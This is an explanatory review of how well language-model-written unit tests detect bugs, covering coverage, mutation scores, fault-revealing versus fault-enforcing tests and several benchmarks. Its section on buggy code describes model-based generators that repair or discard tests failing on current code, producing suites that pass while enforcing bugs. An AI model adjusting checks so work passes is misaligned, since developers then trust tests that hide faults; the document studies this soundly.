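# Quality trends in unit tests and test oracles written by language models

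## What a unit test checks and how its quality is measured

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of a larger program, usually a single function, on chosen inputs and checks the result. Developers store these tests beside the code and rerun them when the code changes, to catch mistakes before release. In *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, a review of 105 papers, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that developers typically spend more than 15% of their time writing unit tests. Researchers have worked for decades on tools that generate tests automatically, and since 2020 a growing number have turned to large language models, which now also write much of the code.

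Zhang and colleagues describe a unit test as having two parts, a test prefix and a test oracle. The prefix is the sequence of statements that brings the code into some state, for instance by calling it on an input. The oracle checks whether the result is right. It usually consists of assertions, which are statements that make the test fail if a condition does not hold. A test with no assertions fails only if the code crashes.

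Take a shop that ships free for orders of 50 or more and otherwise charges 5. In the programming language Python the rule needs four lines:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the programmer typed `>` where `>=` belongs, so that shipping is free only for orders of more than 50. This faulty version returns the right fee for every order except one of exactly 50, which now pays 5. Here are four tests that a person or a model might write for it:

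```python
def test_50_pays_5():
    assert shipping(50) == 5

def test_no_assertion():
    shipping(60)
    shipping(20)

def test_60_and_20():
    assert shipping(60) == 0
    assert shipping(20) == 5

def test_50_pays_0():
    assert shipping(50) == 0
```

Only `test_50_pays_0` fails on the faulty function, so it is the only test that reveals the fault. `test_no_assertion` passes whatever fee the function returns. `test_60_and_20` checks the fee, but only for amounts where the faulty and correct functions return the same result. `test_50_pays_5` tests the amount that exposes the fault but asserts the wrong fee, so it will fail once someone fixes the function.

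### Where the expected result comes from

The faulty function shows only what the program does, so a tester has to learn from somewhere else that the shop intends an order of 50 to ship free. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls the challenge of telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior the test oracle problem. Some oracles come from a formal specification. Others derive from material such as documentation or a previous version of the program, and implicit oracles flag what no program should do, such as crash. Where none of these is adequate, a person has to judge the output.

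Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and asked what could justify each oracle's verdict. For the shop, that could be the published shipping terms, a colleague who knows the policy, an older version of the function, or the current function. Language models add one more possibility, because a verdict may rest only on the model's training, which includes many shops and their delivery offers. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reaches a verdict without a specification. These methods can therefore work on undocumented code, but there is little to support a verdict if someone disputes it.

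Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers most often judge a generated oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, rather than by whether it catches injected faults. Resemblance is a poor measure here because the assertions in `test_50_pays_5` and `test_50_pays_0` differ by a single character.

Existing code is the proper authority for regression tests, which guard against later changes that break behavior that works now. The simplest way to get such a test is to record the current behavior. Barr and colleagues point out the implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as the oracle. If the shop's function is correct, a tool can run it on 20, 50 and 60, record 5, 0 and 0, and produce three good regression tests without any information about the shipping policy. Generators older than language models, such as EvoSuite for Java, work this way. If the function is faulty and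 returns 5 for the order of 50, the tool records that result and produces `test_50_pays_5`. Such suites detect later changes in behavior, according to *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026), but they cannot reveal faults already present in the version they record.

Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) named the two purposes in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, drawing on test generation at Meta. A "hardening" test passes now and guards against future changes, while a "catching" test fails now and may expose a bug. They warn of a "Regression Only Trap", in which a generator keeps only tests that pass on the current version and so cannot catch a bug which that version introduces. A new program has no trusted earlier version, so a tester who wants to know whether it works needs tests that could fail on it now. A user who only asks a model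 to write unit tests for a function hasn't specified which kind they want.

Older test generators had little choice but to assume that the code under test was correct, because they inferred their assertions from the implementation. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, argue that a language model can sometimes infer a function's purpose from its name, its comments or general knowledge instead. They add that most evaluations nevertheless adopted the older tools' measures, which rest on the same assumption.

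### Coverage, mutation score and validity rate

Three ratios recur in the research:

coverage = lines, branches or conditions that the tests execute ÷ all lines, branches or conditions

mutation score = mutants that the tests kill ÷ all mutants

validity rate = generated tests that pass on the reference implementation ÷ all generated tests

The reference implementation is the version of the code that a study treats as correct. A mutant is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault. A test kills a mutant if the test fails when run on it.

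Coverage is the easiest measure to compute and the most popular. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses two of its several levels: statement coverage, the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage, the share of branches they take. Calling the shipping function with only an order of 60 executes two of the three statements in its body and takes one of its two branches, so statement coverage is 67% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding an order of 20 raises both to 100%. `test_no_assertion` makes exactly these two calls, so it has full coverage but checks nothing. Harman and colleagues make the general point that a test whose assertion amounts to `Assert(True)` can execute new lines but will never reveal a bug.

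*Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) divides fault detection into reachability, infection, propagation and revealing. The test must execute the faulty statement, the statement must put the program into a wrong state, the wrong state must spread to the output, and the test must observe it there. An order of 60 executes the faulty comparison but produces no error, since 60 is both "more than 50" and "50 or more". An order of 50 makes the comparison give the wrong result, which leads to a wrong fee. Whether the test reveals the fault then depends on its assertion. Statement and branch coverage measure only the first step, execution.

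A mutation score depends on every step in the chain. For example, suppose the correct shipping function has three mutants. The first changes "50 or more" to "more than 50", the second changes the fee to 6, and the third reverses the condition, so that small orders ship free and large ones are charged. `test_no_assertion` kills none of them. `test_60_and_20` kills the second and third but passes on the first, for a score of 67%. Adding `test_50_pays_0` raises the score to 100%.

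The "more than 50" mutant is also the shop's actual fault, and mutation testing relies on such matches between mutants and real faults. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) includes swapping one comparison operator for another in the basic set of edits that most researchers regard as a minimum. Such edits are based on the "competent programmer hypothesis", which holds that developers write programs that are only a few small changes away from correct. As some support for this, the paper cites a study of code repositories in which the typical defect took three or four tokens (the smallest units of program text) to fix.

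They are more doubtful about the score as a percentage. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that they behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. If all the shop's totals are whole numbers, changing "50 or more" to "more than 49" creates an equivalent mutant. Other mutants are redundant, meaning that any test that kills some other specific mutant kills them too. In the shop, the reversed condition is redundant because every valid check that catches the wrong boundary or the wrong fee also catches it. Without it, the score of `test_60_and_20` falls from 67% to 50%, although the test has not changed. Scores from two studies with different mutants are therefore hard to compare, and a difference of ten or fifteen points may come from the mutants alone.

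The validity rate is the share of tests that pass on the correct function. It is 75% for the four shipping tests, since only `test_50_pays_5` fails. Validity matters when counting kills. A test asserting that an order of 20 pays 7 would fail on every version of the function, so a naive count would credit it with killing all three mutants. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dropping every test that fails on the reference implementation before counting kills. It also runs each suite three times on the reference and removes tests whose outcome varies. A high validity rate alone is easy to achieve, because even `test_no_assertion`, which asserts nothing, is valid.

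### The same measures on faulty code

In a benchmark, the researcher has a correct reference implementation, but a developer who asks a model for tests has only the project's function, which may be faulty. If the mutants are made from the faulty function, one changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", another changes the fee to 6, and the third reverses the condition so that orders of up to 50 ship free. `test_50_pays_5` passes on the faulty function and fails on all three mutants, so it scores 100%, even though the first mutant is the correct program.

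| Test | Branch coverage | Mutants of the correct function killed | Mutants of the faulty function killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_no_assertion` | 100% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| `test_60_and_20` | 100% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| `test_50_pays_0` | 50% | 2 of 3 | not counted: fails on the faulty function |
| `test_50_pays_5` | 50% | not counted: fails on the correct function | 3 of 3 |

If the faulty function is the reference, a suite of `test_60_and_20` and `test_50_pays_5` would reach 100% on coverage, validity and mutation score. The shop would still overcharge every customer whose order came to exactly 50.

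For this reason, Zhao and colleagues chose not to compute mutation scores for tests of buggy code. They explain that mutation testing requires a passing suite, which excludes the tests that expose the bug. The process that Papadakis and colleagues describe in the older literature guards against this by having a person check whether the program's results on the tests are correct and, if they are not, repair the program and start again. Automatic generation tends to skip that step. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) note in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* that generators built on language models treat the code as correct and repair or discard the tests that fail on it. Such a generator would discard `test_50_pays_0` or change it to `test_50_pays_5`.

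### Four outcomes on faulty and corrected code

To learn whether a test finds a particular fault, a researcher can run it twice, once on the faulty code and once on the corrected code. Charoosaei and colleagues name the four possible results:

| On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Kind of test | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing | An order of 50 pays 0 |
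| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing | An order of 50 pays 5 |
| Passes | Passes | Weak | Orders of 60 and 20 pay 0 and 5; also the test with no assertion |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | An order of 20 pays 7 |

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) calls fault-revealing tests "effective" and fault-enforcing tests "misguided". It also shows why tests need to be run on both the buggy and the fixed code. An earlier study had counted every test that passed on buggy code as misguided. When Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests from buggy Java code, about 94% of the tests that passed on that code also passed on the fixed version. Those tests were weak, and counting them as misguided would have overstated the number of misguided tests many times over.

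A fault-enforcing test passes when a model writes it, as Charoosaei and colleagues explain, so the developer gets no warning and the suite gains a little coverage. Once somebody fixes the fault, the test fails on correct code, and a developer has to find out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong from the start.

The label "weak" applies to one fault at a time. `test_60_and_20` is weak against the boundary error but would catch a change in the fee, while `test_no_assertion` would catch only a crash. The four-way sorting puts both in the same row, so separating them requires a mutation score. The sorting also requires a fault with a known fix, so researchers rely on collections of past bugs or inject faults themselves. Benchmarks that start from bug reports count a test as successful only if it falls in the top row of the table, which they call "fail-to-pass".

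Language models' coding scores have risen quickly on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues on which hidden tests grade each fix. The projects' developers had already written those tests. New software has none, so a coding agent (a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop) has to write its own. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". How much this matters in the long run depends on whether tests are improving as fast as the code they check. Coverage and validity can both rise without a suite catching more faults, so the answer has to rest mainly on mutation scores against a correct reference and on counts of fault-revealing and fault-enforcing tests.

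## Statistical studies of whether coverage and mutation scores predict bug detection

Of the 16 evaluations of model-written tests that Zhao and colleagues list, 15 measured coverage, five measured mutation scores and only four counted real bugs. Coverage and mutation scores are useful only if suites with higher scores also find more real bugs. Researchers usually check this with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that two quantities rise together, and a value near 0 means that knowing one barely helps predict the other. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are weak, those from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and those above 0.7 strong.

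### Earlier studies and the dispute over suite size

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java projects. They measured effectiveness by mutants killed, not by real bugs found. Across suites of all sizes, the correlations between coverage and the share of mutants killed were between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites execute more code and kill more mutants simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlations were lower. They dropped to about zero for the date library Joda Time and ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to locate untested code but is a poor target.

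The researchers used two mutation scores. The raw score is the ordinary one, the share of all mutants that a suite kills. The normalized score divides the kills by only the mutants in lines that the suite executes. Suppose a program has 100 mutants. A suite that reaches 50 of them and kills 40 has a raw score of 40% and a normalized score of 80%. Another suite reaches 60 and kills 42, for a raw score of 42% and a normalized score of 70%. The second suite has the higher raw score because it reaches more mutants, although the first tests the code it executes more thoroughly.

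Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, studied 299 real bugs. Most came from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in open-source Java projects with a faulty and a fixed version of each. They drew test suites from a mixture of developers' tests and tests from older generators. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, but they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when suite size was held constant.

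Even so, the best-scoring tenth of equal-sized suites found bugs more often than the average suite. The gain was 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs, counting only bugs with a statistically significant difference. Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants, since only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real bug. Most kills are therefore no evidence that a suite can detect that bug, though a suite that kills nearly every mutant will presumably kill the few relevant ones too.

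Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, objected that comparing only suites of the same size can itself lower the correlation between mutation score and bug detection. For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests available for the Closure compiler reveal a particular bug, and a random suite containing a tenth of the tests finds it 91% of the time. Because so few suites miss the bug, detection varies little between them, and even a perfect relationship with mutation score could produce a correlation of only about 0.56. They add that developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests.

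Chen and colleagues instead added tests one at a time, keeping each test that raised coverage or killed a new mutant. Selecting tests by either measure found more bugs than randomly selecting the same number of tests. Coverage worked at least as well as mutation until there was no more coverage to gain, after which killing further mutants still helped. The low figures from 2014 and 2018 are therefore partly due to the method used in those studies, so they are weak grounds for dismissing either measure.

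### The replication with language models

A language model is usually given one method and writes around ten tests for it, which is unlike drawing tests at random from a whole project. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated both older studies with model-written tests. They selected 318 methods from the 17 projects in Defects4J. Each method has a bug that at least one developer-written test exposes. Eleven models wrote the tests, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Two of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the fixed version of every method and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests.

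A suite counted as finding the bug if it contained at least one fault-revealing test. Most of the analysis uses suites that models wrote from the fixed version, which no longer contained the bug. This imitates regression testing, with the old bug standing in for a mistake that somebody might make later.

For much of the analysis, they drew random batches of 100 methods with their test suites and computed each batch's average coverage, average mutation score and share of bugs found. They then examined the correlations in three ways. The pooled view combines batches from all the models. The view within one model uses only that model's batches, to see whether its higher-scoring batches find more bugs. The view between models uses one point for each of the 13 settings instead of batches, to see whether models with higher scores find more bugs.

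| Measure | Pooled | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | weak, typically below 0.2 | 0.617 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | weak, typically below 0.2 | 0.861 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | weak, typically below 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.475 | weak | 0.863 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.511 | weak | 0.493 (not statistically significant) |

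(Modified condition coverage is a stricter measure that looks at the separate conditions inside each decision.)

Models whose tests covered more branches or killed more mutants found more bugs, but among batches of tests from the same model, neither measure predicted bug detection well. A likely reason is that these batches differ mainly in which methods they contain, and a method with few branches is easy to cover even if its bug is hard to find. The mix of methods matters less when comparing models, since every model wrote tests for the same 318 methods.

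The normalized mutation score, which ignores mutants that the tests never reach, predicted bug detection much less well than the raw score. This suggests that the better models stood out by reaching more of each method. It also means that the two high figures, 0.861 and 0.863, are not independent evidence. Between models, branch coverage and raw mutation score had a correlation of 0.821. Branch coverage ranked these models about as well as mutation testing, which takes far more computation.

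Suite size mattered little, and models that wrote more tests did not find significantly more bugs. When Zhao and colleagues cut every suite to 10 tests, the correlation with bug detection across models was still 0.858 for branch coverage and 0.833 for raw mutation score. With three tests per suite, the correlations were 0.679 and 0.702. They attribute the disagreement with older studies to how the suites were created. A larger random sample of a project's tests tends to score higher on every measure, whereas a model's suite for one method tends to grow with the number of behaviors the method has.

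How the scores were averaged made more difference. The table gives each method equal weight. Pooling all branches and mutants instead lets large methods dominate the total. The correlation between models then falls to 0.542 for branch coverage, just short of statistical significance, and to 0.622 for raw mutation score. A pooled percentage for a whole benchmark is therefore a weaker guide than an average over its methods.

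### When the code already contains the bug

Zhao and colleagues repeated the coverage analysis with test suites that models wrote from buggy code, measuring coverage on that same code. Coverage correlated weakly with bug detection in all three views, including the one between models.

In one of their examples, a Java method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when the program stores them as different types. The buggy version returns "false" for such a pair. When a model was given the fixed version, it wrote a test asserting that the two texts are equal. When the same model was given the buggy version, it wrote a test with the same input but asserted that they are not equal. Both tests execute exactly the same code in the buggy method, so their coverage is identical, but only the first reveals the bug. The second asserts the wrong result,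 so it would fail if the bug were fixed.

A mutation score cannot measure whether tests detect a bug already in the code. It is calculated only from tests that pass on that code, which excludes any test that fails because of the bug.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* measured how well model-written tests detect faults in model-written code. Five models produced faulty solutions to Python programming tasks, and the study kept the hardest fault that each model made on each task, 6,066 in all. It assembled small suites from a pool of model-written tests, matching the whole pool's coverage or mutation score. Suites chosen for branch coverage made the program give a wrong result for 38.9% of the faults, and those chosen for mutation score did so for 32.2%, but their assertions flagged only about 1–2% of the faults.

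This study counted a mutant as killed when the mutation changed the program's output, regardless of what the test expected, so it did not need passing tests. Suites chosen for mutation score still detected hardly any more faults than the others. Detection rates would be higher for ordinary faults, because the study deliberately discarded easy ones. The gap between how often tests triggered a fault and how often they detected it is more informative, and it comes from wrong or missing expected results. When a model wrote new assertions from the task description without seeing the code, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

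### How far the results carry

The strongest correlations in the replication are based on 13 data points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.861 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to very strong. The points are also not fully independent, since two models appear twice and several others share a developer. Similar results at different suite sizes make a chance result less likely, but they come from the same models and the same bugs.

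All the code was Java, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Defects4J is one of the best-known bug collections, so the models may have seen the developers' tests in training. Zhao and colleagues could not rule this out, but they point out that the models wrote substantially different tests for the buggy and fixed versions of the same method, which simple recall would not explain.

Coverage can't rank newer models when they all score nearly the same, even if it ranked earlier models well. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 write tests for 100 Python classes. They compared ten configurations with four prompts each. Among the suites that ran, line and branch coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation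 scores for the ten configurations still differed a little, from 90.2% to 96.2%, but on code this easy they are also nearing their maximum.

### Reading coverage and mutation figures

The evidence best supports using coverage and mutation scores to compare models. If the code is known to be correct and the tests are meant to catch later mistakes, a model whose tests have clearly higher branch coverage or a clearly higher raw mutation score will probably find more bugs. The models must have been given the same code, the scores should be averaged over methods, and they must be far enough below the maximum to differ. A lead of one or two points is too small to show which model finds more bugs.

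Neither coverage nor mutation score shows how good a single suite is. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%. A high mutation score rules out that extreme, but the correlations within one model are too weak to suggest that a suite with a score of 90% will find a particular bug that a suite with 80% misses. Both measures are more useful for finding gaps in a suite, since lines that no test executes certainly need one and a surviving mutant often points to a missing assertion.

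For bugs that are already in the code, neither measure is a guide, and only a direct count of fault-revealing tests will do.

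## Benchmarks of tests written for existing functions and files

The oldest and most common way to evaluate model-written tests is to give a model working code and ask for tests. Researchers then run the tests on that code and measure how many pass, how much of the code they execute and, in some benchmarks, how many mutants they kill. Unlike TestSuiteBench, which starts from specifications, these benchmarks need only existing code. Researchers assume that the code is correct, so the benchmarks suit regression tests.

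### The first benchmarks

*TESTEVAL* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked 17 models to test 210 Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. All the solutions had many branches, and each model wrote 20 tests per solution, one at a time. GPT-4o's tests executed 98.65% of the lines and 97.16% of the branches, but only 52.99% of them asserted the right result. *TESTEVAL* counts a test's coverage even if its assertion is wrong. A model with only 1.3 billion parameters covered 81% of the lines.

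Even models that achieved high coverage could not reliably write a test that executes a specified part of the code. GPT-4o succeeded 81% of the time when asked for a test that executes a particular line, compared with 71% when the prompt did not name the line. When asked for a test that follows a particular sequence of branches, it succeeded 57% of the time, no better than without the instruction.

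In *TestGenEval*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) used real projects instead of puzzles. They took 1,210 source files from 11 popular Python projects in the SWE-bench collection and asked ten models to write a complete test file for each. GPT-4o did best, with an average coverage of 35.2% and a mutation score of 18.8%. The developers' own test files had a median coverage of 60.4%.

TestGenEval counts only tests that pass. GPT-4o produced none for 36% of the files, and those files counted as zeros in the average. On a smaller sample of 160 files, GPT-4o's coverage was 29.7% over all files but 54.0% over those with at least one passing test. Its mutation score likewise rose from 14.7% to 27.3%. Much of the low overall score therefore came from files with no passing test, though the tests that passed still missed almost three-quarters of the mutants.

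In Java, many tests did not compile. In *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026) generated 216,300 tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Mistral models, all dating from 2023 or earlier. Compilation failure rates reached 86%, often because the tests called methods or used packages that did not exist. In *TestBench* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama wrote tests for 108 Java programs. Among the tests that compiled, about as many failed as passed.

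### Comparing scores across years

GPT-4o covered 98.65% of the lines on TestEval and 35.2% on TestGenEval, so a coverage figure means little without the name of the benchmark. TestEval uses LeetCode solutions, which are short and self-contained, while TestGenEval uses files from large projects, which depend on many other files. The two benchmarks also differ in whether a failing test earns credit. A higher score on a newer benchmark is therefore not evidence that models have become better at writing tests.

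The same model's score on the same benchmark can differ by about five points depending on how its tests are selected. In the original TestEval results, five tests from the model DeepSeek-Coder 33B covered 90.3% of the lines, averaged over random groups of five. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.8% from a rerun that used the first five tests instead. TestEval's coverage scores are too close to the maximum to show much further progress, but the share of correct assertions still had plenty of room to rise.

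The best comparison over time comes from Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFileTest*, who ran older and newer models on the same projects with the same prompts. Their benchmark has 60 small projects, 20 each in Python, Java and JavaScript, with two to 15 files per project. The model sees the whole project and writes tests for all of it. These are the Python results for six of the 11 models:

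| Model | Correct tests | Line coverage | Line coverage after manual repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37% | 38% | 63% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 47% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 51% | 74% |
| o1 | 60% | 56% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 77% | 76% | 91% |

Line coverage doubled between GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 3.0 Pro, partly because the newer model made fewer mechanical mistakes. A single wrong import can stop all of a project's tests from running, which reduces its coverage to zero. Doctoral students repaired such mistakes, usually by changing two to six lines per project, and did not change the assertions. The repairs shrank the gap between the two models from 38 points to 28, so most of it had some other cause. Gemini 3.0 Pro could also do much of the repair itself. When it was given the error messages and tried again, its coverage rose to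 87%, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed at about 40%.

This is progress, but the evidence is limited. With 20 projects per language, one broken import can move a score by up to five points. The newest model also didn't always score highest. In JavaScript, o1 covered 87% of the lines and Gemini 3.0 Pro only 68%. MultiFileTest has no mutation scores, so it shows that more tests run and that they execute more code, but not directly that they catch more faults. Coverage has ranked models fairly well on correct code, so fault detection has likely improved somewhat. After the manual repairs, the most common remaining error in all three languages was a wrong expected value.

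### Tests that models may have memorized

These benchmarks consist of public code, which models also train on. A model that has seen the developers' tests for a function may reproduce them instead of working out what to test. The risk is greatest for popular projects, which both TestGenEval and MultiFileTest deliberately chose. This risk also affects comparisons over time, since newer models may have trained on more copies of the same projects.

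Jain and colleagues checked for memorization by measuring how predictable ten of their benchmark's tests were to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The tests were less predictable to it than common code from GitHub, which suggests that it had not memorized them. But a check of ten tests on one small model is weak evidence about GPT-4o, which is far larger and had the top score.

Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of leaked tests on a larger scale. They searched The Stack v2, a huge collection of public source code, for Python functions that have many branches and do not depend on the rest of their project. Their main benchmark, ULT, contains the 3,909 functions for which they found no tests in the collection. A second one, PLT, contains the same functions plus 14,260 others for which they did find tests. Twelve open models, none with more than 33 billion parameters, wrote five tests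 per function:

| Average over 12 models | ULT (no public tests found) | PLT (mostly functions with public tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | 12.6% | 44.5% |
| Line coverage | 45.1% | 55.1% |
| Branch coverage | 30.2% | 40.1% |

Because PLT includes all of ULT, the table understates the contrast. The validity rate for only the functions with public tests works out to about 53%. The paper's abstract gives 41.3% for ULT, but no model exceeds 22% in the detailed results. The paper also reports mutation scores, but three models have identical scores on TestEval to two decimal places, which looks like an error.

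Memorization may well explain part of the gap, but the data are not enough to determine how much. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to memorization, arguing that leaked tests are the only difference between the two groups of functions. That claim is too strong, because developers do not choose at random which functions to test. Functions with a clear purpose and simple inputs are more likely to have tests and are also easier for a model to test. The comparison controls for the number of paths through each function but not for differences like these.

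Another precaution is to use code that is newer than the models. Ouédraogo and colleagues included projects released after May 2023, and *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on files that developers had changed since January 2025 (January 2024 for Java). But a recently changed file may still be mostly old code, and a cut-off date no longer ensures that the code is unseen once newer models have trained on later data.

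### Missing inputs and weak assertions

Coverage and mutation scores measure how much a test suite misses, but not what kinds of things it misses. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) introduced BlindSpotEval, a method for identifying those kinds, and applied it to ObligBench, a collection of Java functions from The Stack v2. The main set has 895 functions, chosen from those in the most complex 5% by at least one of two standard measures. A search of The Stack v2 found no likely existing tests for them.

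Four models wrote the tests: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. None of them was among the strongest models available by then. Each model worked in four ways:

- It wrote the tests directly from the code.
- It planned the tests before writing them.
- It planned and wrote the tests, then revised them once after seeing which mutants had survived.
- It worked through Panta, an existing tool that looks for paths the tests have not yet executed.

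This produced 14,320 generated tests, each of which is a whole test file for one function.

Of these files, 19.7% failed to compile or run. Another 7.5% were placeholders from Panta, whose only assertion is always true. Wrong assertions accounted for 623 files, which is 22% of those that failed to compile or run and 4.4% of all files. Shi and colleagues report this as 15.6% of failures, but they also count the placeholders as failures. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced more than half of all the excluded files, while the other three models had failure rates between 13% and 18%.

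BlindSpotEval then applies three measures to the remaining 10,329 files.

**Boundary inputs** are values at the edges of what a function might receive. A program derives a list of them from the function's code. The list includes zero and a negative value for each number, an empty value for each text or list, and null, which means "no object" in Java, for each object. If the code compares an input with a constant, the list also includes values below, at and above that constant. For the shipping function, these would be totals below, at and above 50, along with zero and a negative total. The score is the share of listed values that the tests supply, regardless of what the tests assert.

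**Control-flow alternatives** are the different paths execution can take. For each "if", one mutant makes the condition always true and another makes it always false, and the tests get full credit only if they detect both. Other mutants empty a catch block, which handles an error, or a default block, which handles any case the programmer did not list. Only a failed assertion counts as detection, so a test gets no credit if the mutant merely crashes.

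**Assertion strength** is the share of mutants that make an assertion fail, counting only mutants in places that the tests reach. These mutants change a returned value or the type of an exception, which is Java's signal that something has gone wrong.

| What the tests had to do | Score |
|---|---|
| Supply both values of a true-or-false input | over 93% |
| Supply an empty input | 38.8% |
| Supply a null input | 34.8% |
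| Supply a negative input | 23.8% |
| Detect a changed "if" condition | 0.448 |
| Detect an emptied default block | 0.312 |
| Detect an emptied catch block | 0.100 |
| Detect a changed return value | 0.842 |
| Detect a changed exception type | 0.625 |
| Detect default values inside a returned object | 0.325 |

The results help to separate two faults that are easy to confuse. A test can have a weak assertion, or it can lack the input that matters. In the shop, `test_60_and_20` checks the exact fee but never tries an order of 50. The following test has the opposite problem:

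```python
def test_50_is_not_negative():
    assert shipping(50) >= 0
```

The second test uses the right order, but it accepts any non-negative fee, including the wrong fee of 5. Both tests pass on the faulty function. The first needs another input and the second needs a stricter assertion, so a developer who knows only that a mutant survived doesn't know what to fix.

On ObligBench, missing inputs were the larger problem. Once a test reached a return value, its assertions usually detected a change. They scored highest on true-or-false results (0.899) and lower on numbers (0.781) and collections such as lists (0.710). When a function returned an object, tests often detected that the object was missing, but much less often that it held the wrong contents. For example, a shop's test might check that an order exists but not check the address on it. The score for wrong contents, 0.325, is less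 certain than the others because it rests on only 163 cases. Incomplete checks also explain the lower score for exceptions, since a test that accepts any kind of exception cannot detect a change from one kind to another.

The catch-block score could reflect either fault, because a mutant survives if no test reaches the block or if the assertions miss the change. Shi and colleagues think the main cause is a preference for ordinary inputs, since a test usually has to make something go wrong before a catch block runs. But 0.100 probably exaggerates the problem, because some catch blocks only write a message to a log, and a typical assertion wouldn't detect that such a block had been emptied.

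The input scores may also be too harsh. BlindSpotEval requires a null test for every object a function receives and a negative test for every number, even if the function was never meant to handle such values. A sensible developer would skip some of these tests. The program also could not determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs in the tests, so it may have missed some boundary values. These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 23.8% and 93%.

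Models can often supply the missing values but don't do so by default. GPT-5.4 covered 33% of the null cases when it wrote tests directly and 66% when it planned first. For inputs exactly equal to a constant in the code, which is where the shop's fault lies, planning raised its score from 50% to 95%. Complicated code is not the only cause of these omissions. When GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 wrote tests for 700 simple functions, negative and empty inputs were again among the values they most often left out.

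By contrast, assertions were the main weakness in the earlier study of faulty Python code written by models. The difference is probably due to whether the tested code is correct. ObligBench treats its functions as correct, so a model can read the expected result from the code. Doing the same with faulty code produces a wrong assertion.

People also tend to test normal inputs and neglect unusual ones. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "happy-path bias" in human-written tests, but they did not run any human-written tests on ObligBench, so their results cannot show whether models are better or worse than developers at avoiding it. For algorithm problems, *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that human experts were still well ahead of the leading models at writing test cases that expose faults.

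### Correct tests that count as failures

If ObligBench contained the faulty shipping function, `test_50_pays_0` would be classed with the 623 files that have wrong assertions. Some of those files may correctly test what the function should do, because Shi and colleagues checked that their functions compile and run, but not that they do what their programmers intended. To find out whether a model's tests would expose an existing bug, researchers have to give the model code that they know is faulty.

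## Experiments that ask models to test faulty code

To find out whether generated tests would expose an existing bug, researchers usually start with bugs that somebody has already fixed. They ask a model to write tests for the faulty version of a function and, in a separate prompt, for the corrected version. They then run every test on both versions. Since the prompts differ only in the bug, the bug is the likely cause of any large difference between the two sets of tests.

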